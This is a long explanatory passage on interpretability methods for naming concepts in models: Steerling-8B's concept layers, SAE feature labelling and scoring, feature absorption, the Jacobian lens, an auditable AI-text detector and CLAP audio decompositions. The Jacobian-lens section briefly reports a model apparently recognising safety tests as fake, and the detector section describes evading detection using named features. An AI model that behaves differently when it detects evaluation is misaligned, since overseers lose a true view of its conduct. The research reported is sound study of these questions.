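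To build the list, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model tagged each chunk with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone, and then trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

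Language models named and assigned nearly all the concepts, and the labels became less relevant at each stage. Another language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk of text from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts built from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2, meaning the concept is minimally present, as a success. Steerling-8B therefore learned from many labels that fit their texts only loosely.

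Guide Labs also asked people to judge the concepts and their names. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw words that were unusually common in the text chunks labelled with it. In 55 percent of responses, they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they called them incoherent or noisy. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, at least for the few concepts tested. But the word lists came from the labelled texts, not from Steerling-8B, so the study can't show what its concepts represent.

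Each concept in the model has a learned vector that makes some tokens more likely. In another test, a language model rated how well each vector's most favoured tokens matched the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The release post for Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts in new text.

The labels don't mark which words in a chunk express a concept. If k is the concept's score at token t, training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

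$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Three tokens with scores of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, the same as a single token with a score of 0.875. The labels therefore don't ensure that the right word gets a high score.

### The cost in performance

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The first results column gives the average over seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The second gives the average without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calculated from the scores Guide Labs lists.

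| Model | All seven (%) | Without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of their average. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, where its score rose from 14 to 44 percent after a final stage of training with more mathematics and code. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports, whose test conditions may differ.

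These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data and design. To isolate it, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layers on the same data. It concludes that the concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, since the largest of these runs used about 250 times less computing power than Steerling-8B. The concept layers also make up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are a poor guide to the largest. The fitted curves imply that, at a large enough scale, models with concepts would predict text better than models without them. This is probably an artefact of how much the concept layers hurt the small models, and Guide Labs warns that the fitted improvement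 is likely too steep.

All the results for Steerling-8B above come from its developer, Guide Labs. The weights are public, so others can repeat the benchmarks and examine the concepts. However, the release did not include the training code, which makes the comparisons between training methods much harder to check.

### How much of a prediction goes through the names

Before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design in which "every prediction must go through concepts". It replaced the hidden state h, the vector from which an ordinary model predicts a token, with a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts plus a weighted sum of vectors for "unknown" concepts. The model learned the unknown concepts without labels, so even in this design predictions could go through unnamed units.

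Steerling-8B has 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many as named ones. For each token, it uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts. People can try to name the unknown ones afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that seem to represent British spelling and the word "you" in six languages.

The finished model also has a third part, the residual ε, which contains whatever the concepts miss:

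$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

Here k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts, and û is that of the unknown ones. The final layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. Guide Labs presents this exactness as an important advantage over methods that explain a model after training.

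But the residual also cancels out the concepts. Suppose one component of h is 10, and the named and unknown concepts contribute 3 and 5, so the residual is 2. If the named concepts contributed 1 instead, the residual would be 4 and the sum would still be 10. The final layer therefore receives the same vector as it would without any concepts. Random vectors plus a residual would also sum exactly to h, so the exact split doesn't show that the concepts matter.

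Training makes the model use the concepts. One loss term trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, which shrinks the residual. Training also randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, so the model can't rely on it completely. Another loss term discourages linear overlap between named and unknown concepts, but non-linear overlap is still possible, as in the CB-LLM.

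Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its software documentation. To measure its share, the Guide Labs report compares the sizes of the contributions to a token's score:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

The finished model averages 87.6 percent. This figure includes both named and unknown concepts, and in principle the unknown ones could account for nearly all of it. The percentage can also be high when large contributions cancel. If the named concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the formula gives 8/9, or 89 percent, even though the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

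Removing the residual is a better test. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, performance on several benchmarks changed little, so the model apparently doesn't need it for some tasks. But the unknown concepts stayed in place, so the result doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. Guide Labs also trained a smaller model with and without the residual and tested it on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation and where guessing would score 25 percent. The model scored only about 31 percent when trained without the residual, compared with 36 percent when trained with it, so having the residual during training helped it learn.

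Ismail and colleagues also found that small classifiers, called probes, detected the labelled concepts better from the concept layers' output than from the residual. Guide Labs notes in its later report that a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The residual makes this a serious possibility, although training does discourage it. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. A transformer with 32 layers produces the concept scores, and the split into concepts explains only the last step.

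### Changing the concepts

If the named concepts control the output, changing them should change the text in the expected way. Guide Labs tested this near the end of the main training run with 72 randomly chosen concepts. It added each concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers of the transformer and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for concept expression and for quality. The averages were 1.07 and 0.97. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead gave 0.91 and 1.59, which is better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength Guide Labs tried.

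Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such changes in the model's training. It therefore added four short training phases in which it injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words associated with it. By the end of the final training stage, the scores had risen to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This training makes the model more useful, but it weakens steering as evidence of how the model normally works. A model can learn to write about football when someone adds the football vector and still rely on unnamed units when it writes about football without the vector. Because the vector enters before the concept layers, it can also affect the unknown concepts and the residual.

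A more direct test would change the scores in the concept layer. For a football report, this would mean setting every named concept related to football to zero and leaving the unknown concepts and the residual unchanged. If the model still predicts "goalkeeper" as confidently as before, the unnamed part carries the topic and the named concepts have little effect. If the model becomes much less confident about football words but predicts other words as well as before, the named concepts affect its predictions in the way their names suggest. Removing the entire unnamed part would be less informative, because that part also has to supply the grammar and detail that no list of topics contains.

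## Naming the features of a language model after training

Most language models have no layer of named concepts. To build a concept vocabulary for a trained model, researchers take its neurons, or the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in it, and name each one. There can be millions of features, so they have another language model label them. The names are easy to generate and usually sound sensible, but it is hard to find out which are wrong.

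### Predicting a neuron's activations from its name

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 name all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. To test the name, they then asked GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a passage from the name alone. This is simulation scoring, and the score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

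$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\, \sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron activates on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", and GPT-4 names it "the word stop". For "please don't stop the music", GPT-4 correctly predicts an activation on "stop" and nowhere else, so the score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, is 1. For "the bus stop was empty", it again predicts an activation on "stop", but the neuron stays inactive. Across the ten words of both sentences, the correlation falls to 0.67. If the test includes no sentences like the second, the mistake goes unnoticed. The research organisation EleutherAI uses a similar example to explain why simulation scoring favours recall, the share of activating text that a name covers, over precision, the share of the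 covered text that activates the neuron.

Most of GPT-4's names scored poorly even on this lenient test, and people wrote better ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had names that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) then tested the names more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron activates on all text about the named concept and on no other text, and whether it affects how the model handles that concept. Even the names assigned with the most confidence had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the named concepts.

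### Detection scores for SAE features

SAE features should be easier to name than polysemantic neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline for naming SAE features in bulk. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE and collects 32-token passages that activate each feature. For each feature, Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, receives 40 of these passages with the activating words marked and writes a short name.

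In detection scoring, a judge model reads a feature's name and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature activates anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct decisions. Like their other main tests, it doesn't measure how strongly the feature activates at each token. The table shows an invented test of the name "complaints about restaurant service".

| Passage | Feature active? | Judge's answer |
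|---|---|---|
| We waited fifty minutes for our pasta. | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody took our order for half an hour. | Yes | Yes |
| The starters arrived after nine. | Yes | Yes |
| It took three requests to get the bill. | Yes | Yes |
| Our train sat outside Leeds for an hour. | Yes | No |
| The waiter was rude about my accent. | No | Yes |
| The pasta was superb. | No | No |
| The museum has a new roof. | No | No |
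| She scored twice in the first half. | No | No |
| Rub the butter into the flour. | No | No |

The judge is right about eight of the ten passages, so the score is 0.8. The two mistakes suggest that the feature responds to delays of any kind, which the current name doesn't convey. The name "complaints about long waits" would have scored 1.

The example deliberately includes a rude waiter, but in practice the passages that don't activate the feature are usually random text, where rude waiters are rare. If a random passage had replaced the one about the rude waiter, the wrong name would have scored 0.9. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using passages that activate similar features instead.

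A balanced test also doesn't reflect how rare most features are. Suppose a feature activates in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the feature activates. Among a million passages, the judge would pick out 800 correctly and 199,800 wrongly. A name with a detection score of 0.8 may therefore be nearly useless for finding the feature in ordinary text.

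Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that did not. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the median detection score was 0.74 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.70 for one with 16,000. It was 0.59 for neurons, even counting only the 32 most active at each token. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an SAE with 262,000 features scored 0.83 and neurons scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. SAE features are easier to name than neurons, but the judge still answers wrongly about a quarter of the time when given a typical Gemma name. A better labeller would probably not help much, since names by Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human annotators all had medians of 0.74 or 0.75.

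In a related test, called fuzzing, a judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. One feature's name, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right words when they were marked, but the name was too vague for it to pick out the passages that contain them.

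Checking names costs far more than writing them, which will tempt anyone short of money to skip the check. Paulo and colleagues estimate that naming a million features costs about 200 dollars, while detection scoring with Llama costs about 5,900 dollars and simulation at least 36,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of 5 dollars for naming 540 features and 45 dollars for scoring them.

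### Names that fit only the strongest examples

The labeller can only describe the passages it sees, and earlier methods showed it the ones that activate a feature most. For one Gemma feature, those passages led to a name about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. Passages from the full range of activations led to a name that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first name had a detection score of 0.74 and the second 0.93. The feature probably responds partly to the letters "buff", which the first name doesn't reflect.

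Showing the labeller a wider range of passages can also lead to a worse name. For another feature, the labeller used the strongest examples to write a name about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. With random examples, it missed the pattern and wrote a vague name about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Across all the features, names based on the full range had a slightly higher median score, 0.74 compared with 0.72. The difference is small on average because the two methods fail on different features.

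Names also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists two names for one GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 linked it to the name "Random", while GPT-4o mini linked it to the word "random" in publishing or media. Both would fit text about the publisher Random House, but they would lead to different predictions for text about a random number.

### Naming a feature by its effect on the output

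A name drawn from activating text describes what triggers a feature but not what the feature then does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate name in either case.

Some features are much easier to name by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma, which they call an output feature, that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that trigger it have no simple pattern, and its ordinary name had a detection score of only 0.6. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) for the general problem that names drawn from activating text can miss a feature's effect on the output.

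To name features by their effects, Paulo and colleagues cut prompts off at the first word that activates a feature, raise the feature's value and record which next tokens become more likely. A labeller summarises them. If the tokens are "4", "10" and "40", for example, the name might be "numbers". To score the name z, they let the model write up to eight tokens with the feature raised and again without the change. They then measure how much more likely the judge finds the name after reading the first text:

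$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})]$$

If the judge gives "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after the changed text and 0.005 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Comparisons use the same strength of change, because a strong enough change would make almost any feature easy to name by making it produce the same words every time.

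Names based on features' effects scored higher for real SAE features than for random ones, and higher than names shuffled between features. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have higher effect scores, though the correlation was weak. Some features may therefore seem meaningless only because researchers looked at the inputs that activate them and not at their effects. Effects were hard to name for features in early layers, which are far from the output. Raising a feature above its usual strength may also produce effects that it doesn't normally have.

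### Features with unexpected exceptions

A name can be right about nearly everything a feature responds to and still hide exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for the first letters of words, a task where the correct answer is always known. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations could identify a word's first letter, and for each letter they looked for the SAE feature that came closest to doing the same.

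One feature, with an F1 score of 0.81, seemed to represent "starts with S". Yet it stayed inactive on the word "short", which the model could spell correctly. A feature for the word "short" itself activated instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount in total.

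Chanin and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the "short" feature represented the word's first letter in place of the general "starts with S" feature. They call this feature absorption. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but this effect disappeared when they took out the feature's "starts with S" component first and then removed the rest.

The penalty that keeps a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features sparse can cause it to switch off a general feature when a more specific one is active. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction activates both at 1, which adds 2 to the penalty on total activation. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct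 the activations equally well on its own, with a value of √2, about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever "short" appears. This can happen whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies starting with S.

In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, though it still recovered the two unrelated features. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was greater in SAEs with more features or with fewer active at a time, which is a problem because researchers often want many specific features.

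Their measure probably underestimates the problem. It counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, where the information about the letter has moved to a later token. Two years later, *Tree SAE* (2026), which deals with hierarchical features, still measured absorption with first letters. First letters are easy to check, but these results don't show how common absorption is for a concept such as "complaint".

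Renaming the feature does not fix this. "Words starting with S" is a fair description, and "words starting with S except 'short' and some others" would require a list of exceptions that people can't guess in advance. If a complaint feature had lost the word "refund" in the same way, it could stay inactive on an angry demand for a refund, so its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model had detected no complaint.

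### Having a model put a feature into words

SAEVerbalizer skips the activating passages and gives a language model the feature itself. Meng and colleagues take the feature's decoder direction v, its column in the SAE's decoder matrix, and add it to the activations h of a language model while it processes a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength. At the usual α of 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activations. The later layers then produce a name.

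A model can hardly name an injected feature without being trained to do so. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers after the injection point on pairs of features and names from Neuronpedia, which another language model had filtered for quality. They then tested the model on features it had not seen in training and counted how often a judge found that its name matched Neuronpedia's. The table gives results for the largest model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

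| Training pairs | Names that met the training standard (%) | Stricter standard (%) | Stricter standard, features the SAE prioritises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

Even 1,500 pairs were enough for a large improvement. The trained model also worked on a different SAE for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5 and 65.9 percent, so it had not just memorised one set of features. Smaller models did much worse, and at 1 billion parameters agreement never exceeded 35.5 percent.

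When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". Reversing a feature's direction changed its meaning without simply negating it; "lessons learned", for instance, became "lesson plan". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model responds to the direction and doesn't just look up the nearest feature from its training.

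The percentages measure agreement with names that came from each feature's strongest examples. If Neuronpedia gives the buffer feature its narrow name, the trained model gets credit for repeating that name and loses credit for giving a better one. It does sometimes seem to find a better name. For a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it wrote "forever", the word where the feature's strongest activations consistently occur. Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They tested only Gemma models, with one training run for each set-up.

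SAEVerbalizer also receives only a feature's decoder direction. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature's decoder direction was perfect, and the exceptions came from the encoder, which determines when the feature activates. SAEVerbalizer would therefore presumably label a feature "starts with S" even if the feature ignores "short".

### Directions for words the model could say

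In July 2026, a paper from Anthropic avoided the need for a labeller by starting from the model's own tokens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes the activations at one layer and measures how a small change there affects the final layer, now and at all later positions. It then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

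$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying by the model's last matrix, which turns final activations into a score for each token, gives one direction per token at every layer, and each direction is named after its token. Applied to particular activations, the lens produces a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to output.

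The averaging separates verbalizable directions, which favour a word in many contexts, from directions that lead to a word only in a particular prompt. In a single prompt, a direction might lead to the word "yes" only because the question calls for a yes or a no. Over 1,000 different prompts, such effects mostly cancel out.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the lens output included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". A labeller working from the text alone would have had no reason to propose them.

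Gurnee and colleagues also describe activations as sums of a few of these word directions, with no negative weights, much as SpLiCE does for images. They call the set of possible sums the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, they sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing those directions could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. This is stronger evidence than a detection score because it links the words to changes in the model's behaviour.

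However, the lens covers only part of the model. Its words are single tokens, so a phrase like "complaint about service" has no direction of its own, although Gurnee and colleagues discuss extensions to phrases. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, including much of what supports fluent writing. An SAE can still find those features, but they may be the hardest to put into words.

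### A detector of AI-written text

Detecting AI-written text is a good practical test of named features, because a student accused of using a chatbot deserves to know why. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) build a detector whose inputs are all named features. They trained Gemma 2 to recognise AI-written text, fitted SAEs to four of its layers and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite name the features in at most 20 words each. They tested each name by having Gemini use it to predict how strongly the feature activates in 50 documents, and kept the features whose predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true activations. The final classifier uses a weighted sum of each remaining feature's maximum activation in the text.

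They also built versions from SAEs of the original Gemma 2, without training the language model itself for detection. The table gives F1 scores in percent. COLING and RAID are large collections of human- and AI-written text, and the detectors were trained only on COLING.

| Detector | COLING, same sources as training | COLING, final test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
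| Named features of that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features of original Gemma 2, SAEs adapted to the data | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Named features of original Gemma 2, SAEs unchanged | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Grammar and style statistics | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

Restricting the classifier to well-named features usually reduced its performance only slightly, but the version with unchanged SAEs fell from 88.9 to 80.9 percent on the final COLING test set. On unfamiliar text, the best named version clearly beat the opaque detector, which had apparently learned patterns specific to its training data. The best named version may still not be accurate enough to justify accusing people of using AI. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts, it misses about 11 percent of AI texts in the final COLING test set.

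The names were most useful when the detectors seemed too accurate. All the trained detectors were almost perfect on a collection of academic peer reviews, and people could see why from the named features. A feature for double colons after bold headings activated in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for the word "thorough", activated in 79,708 reviews by Llama and 9,606 by people. By contrast, "see" used to point to something elsewhere appeared in 42,744 human reviews and 755 by AI. With this information, a person can decide whether punctuation is a fair reason to call a review machine-written. Dugan and colleagues think it sometimes is, if a formatting habit is consistent across contexts, but a detector that depends on double colons will fail as soon as someone deletes them.

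To test the names more directly, Dugan and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove only the property a name describes. If the name is right, the feature's value should fall and the classifier's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. For the named features of the trained detector, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on COLING. The rewriting also changed other features, though less than the intended one. The test is demanding because it uses the name to make a specific change and then checks whether that change happens. The results support the names as explanations of the new classifier, which is a simple weighted sum, but the original detector may combine the same features differently.

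Some names were still too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the name "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn names into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the names were nearly perfect, while the others matched more text than their features activated on. A student who asks why the detector flagged an essay could therefore get a reason that also applies to many essays it did not flag.

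The names also make the detectors easier to evade. A plain request to make AI text sound more human changed the classification of at most 8.7 percent of documents. When Gemini received a list of the active features by name, and repeated the rewriting three times with an updated list, the classification changed for 60 to 100 percent, depending on the detector and the data. Dugan and colleagues take this to suggest that the lists are fairly complete, since removing the named features usually left too little other evidence for the detector to recognise the text as AI-written.

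## Describing a sound as a weighted list of words

The Jacobian lens names a language model's directions after the model's tokens. Researchers can't do this for an audio network because it works on recordings, so they first need a way to link sounds to words. CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) provides one by embedding recordings and texts in the same space, as CLIP does for images and texts.

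The SpLiCE method for images works for sound almost unchanged when used with CLAP. It rebuilds a recording's embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings, and the words and their weights serve as a description. These descriptions are easy to read and lose almost no accuracy. However, very different sets of words can rebuild the same embedding about equally well, and part of the embedding has no counterpart in text embeddings.

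### How CLAP brings sounds and texts together

Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) trained the original CLAP model on 128,010 pairs of recordings and texts. An audio encoder receives a five-second excerpt of the recording as a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A text encoder receives the matching text. A layer after each encoder converts its output to 1,024 numbers.

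Training takes N pairs at a time and compares every recording with every text by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The loss, as Li, Doddipatla and Woodland (2026), in *Text-Prompted CLAP*, define it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(a_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

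Here a and t are the embeddings of a recording and a text, s is their cosine similarity, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The first term is small when each recording is closer to its own text than to the other N − 1 texts. The second term compares each text with the N recordings in the same way.

The loss in this formula depends only on differences between similarities. If a recording has a similarity of 0.4 with its own caption and 0.1 with all others, the loss is the same as if those values were 0.9 and 0.6. Training therefore never requires a sound and its caption to have the same embedding.

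To classify a new recording, CLAP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "this is a sound of rain", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, the original CLAP was right 82.6 percent of the time with that sentence and 78.6 percent with "i can hear rain". So a word's place in the space depends partly on surrounding words that don't describe the sound.

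CLAP also learns only the links between sounds and words that its training texts provide. The original model recognised emotions in one set of voice recordings with 17.8 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Elizalde and colleagues suggest this is because the captions rarely describe what people say or how they say it. Supervised training on emotion labels raised the accuracy to 68.3 percent, so the recordings do contain the information. Newer versions do better. The extended CLAP by Li and colleagues reaches 34.8 percent on the same set without such training.

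Each recording gets a single embedding that mixes many properties. Li and colleagues searched a collection of musical recordings for those closest to a given one. Among the five nearest, 57 percent had the same kind of instrument, but among the twenty nearest only 38 percent did, apparently because other properties also affected the ranking. When they combined the audio with a question about the instrument, the figures were 78 and 76 percent. An ordinary CLAP embedding has to be decomposed in some way before anyone can tell which properties it contains.

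### Rebuilding a recording from 2,000 words

Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, took their words from FSD50K, a collection of over 50,000 recordings to which people had attached 20,793 different tags. They preferred tags to a list from a language model because a language model might leave out concepts that matter for some sounds. They built three lists of 2,000 words each:

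- The baseline list contains the most frequent English tags, without expletives.
- The pruned list starts from the 10,000 most frequent tags. Zhang and colleagues removed misspellings, numbers and single letters, and merged synonyms and words with the same root. "Cough", "coughs" and "coughing" became "cough".
- The clustered list starts from the same 10,000 tags. An algorithm sorted their text embeddings into 2,000 groups, and the tag nearest the centre of each group went on the list.

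As in SpLiCE, the words' text embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. For the embedding z of a recording, the method finds the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

This kind of fit is called a non-negative Lasso. The penalty λ applies to the total weight, so a larger λ leaves fewer words. With λ at 0.15, a recording gets 35 to 45 words, and with λ at 0.05 it gets 90 to 100.

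Suppose a recording has the two-dimensional embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the list contains "rain" at (1, 0), "tap" at (0, 1) and "shower" at (0.8, 0.6). "Shower" alone rebuilds the embedding exactly with a total weight of 1. "Rain" at 0.8 and "tap" at 0.6 also rebuild it exactly, but with a total weight of 1.4. With λ at 0.1, the fit therefore gives "shower" a weight of 0.95 and leaves out the other two words.

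If someone deletes "shower" from the list, the fit gives "rain" a weight of 0.75 and "tap" a weight of 0.55. The rebuilt vector, (0.75, 0.55), has a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 with the recording. By that measure the new description is as good as the old one, yet a reader would now imagine bad weather and a running tap. Conversely, if the recording contained rain and a tap, and CLAP gave it the same embedding, the fit with the complete list would still produce "shower", because the penalty favours one word over two.

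Reading the weights as amounts of different sounds also assumes that the embedding of a mixture is a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues checked this for CLIP by placing two pictures on one canvas. The embedding of the combined picture was roughly the average of the two separate embeddings, and its cosine similarity to the best reconstruction from those two was about 0.76. An equally simple test for sound would be to mix two recordings, but Zhang and colleagues report only selected examples in which the words match several sources in a clip.

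They also averaged the weights over whole classes of recordings. For the class "beach", the top words after "beach" itself were "splashing" and "children", which suggested to them that the recordings came from beaches where people swim. Averaging the weights this way could save a lot of listening. But CLAP might also have learned to associate beaches with children from its training texts, so it would be worth checking some of the recordings by ear first.

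### Equal scores for different words

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rebuilt embedding Cw could replace the original. They used the baseline list, 90 to 100 words per recording, and a later Microsoft CLAP model trained on 4.6 million pairs. The table gives zero-shot results in percent. The margins are confidence intervals from resampling the test recordings.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain CLAP | Rebuilt from words |
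|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | Accuracy | 82.3 | 82.8 ± 0.6 |
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | Accuracy | 93.9 | 93.7 ± 1.1 |
| VocalSound (coughs, laughter and similar) | Accuracy | 80.0 | 82.1 ± 1.1 |
| TUT2017 (types of place) | Accuracy | 53.8 | 55.6 ± 2.7 |
| DCASE2017 (sound events) | F1 | 46.6 | 47.0 ± 2.1 |
| AudioSet (527 kinds of sound) | Mean average precision | 26.8 | 26.5 ± 0.7 |

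Only the improvement on VocalSound exceeds its margin, so accuracy stayed roughly the same overall. On Clotho, a collection of captioned recordings, the rebuilt embeddings ranked the right caption first for 24.0 percent of recordings, compared with 22.9 percent for plain CLAP.

This result is useful to anyone using the rebuilt embeddings, but it is weak evidence that the words are right. The classifier compares the vector Cw with the embeddings of the class names, so if Cw is close to z, most predictions stay the same whichever words produced it. In the two-dimensional example, "shower" and the combination of "rain" and "tap" would give nearly the same predictions on any task.

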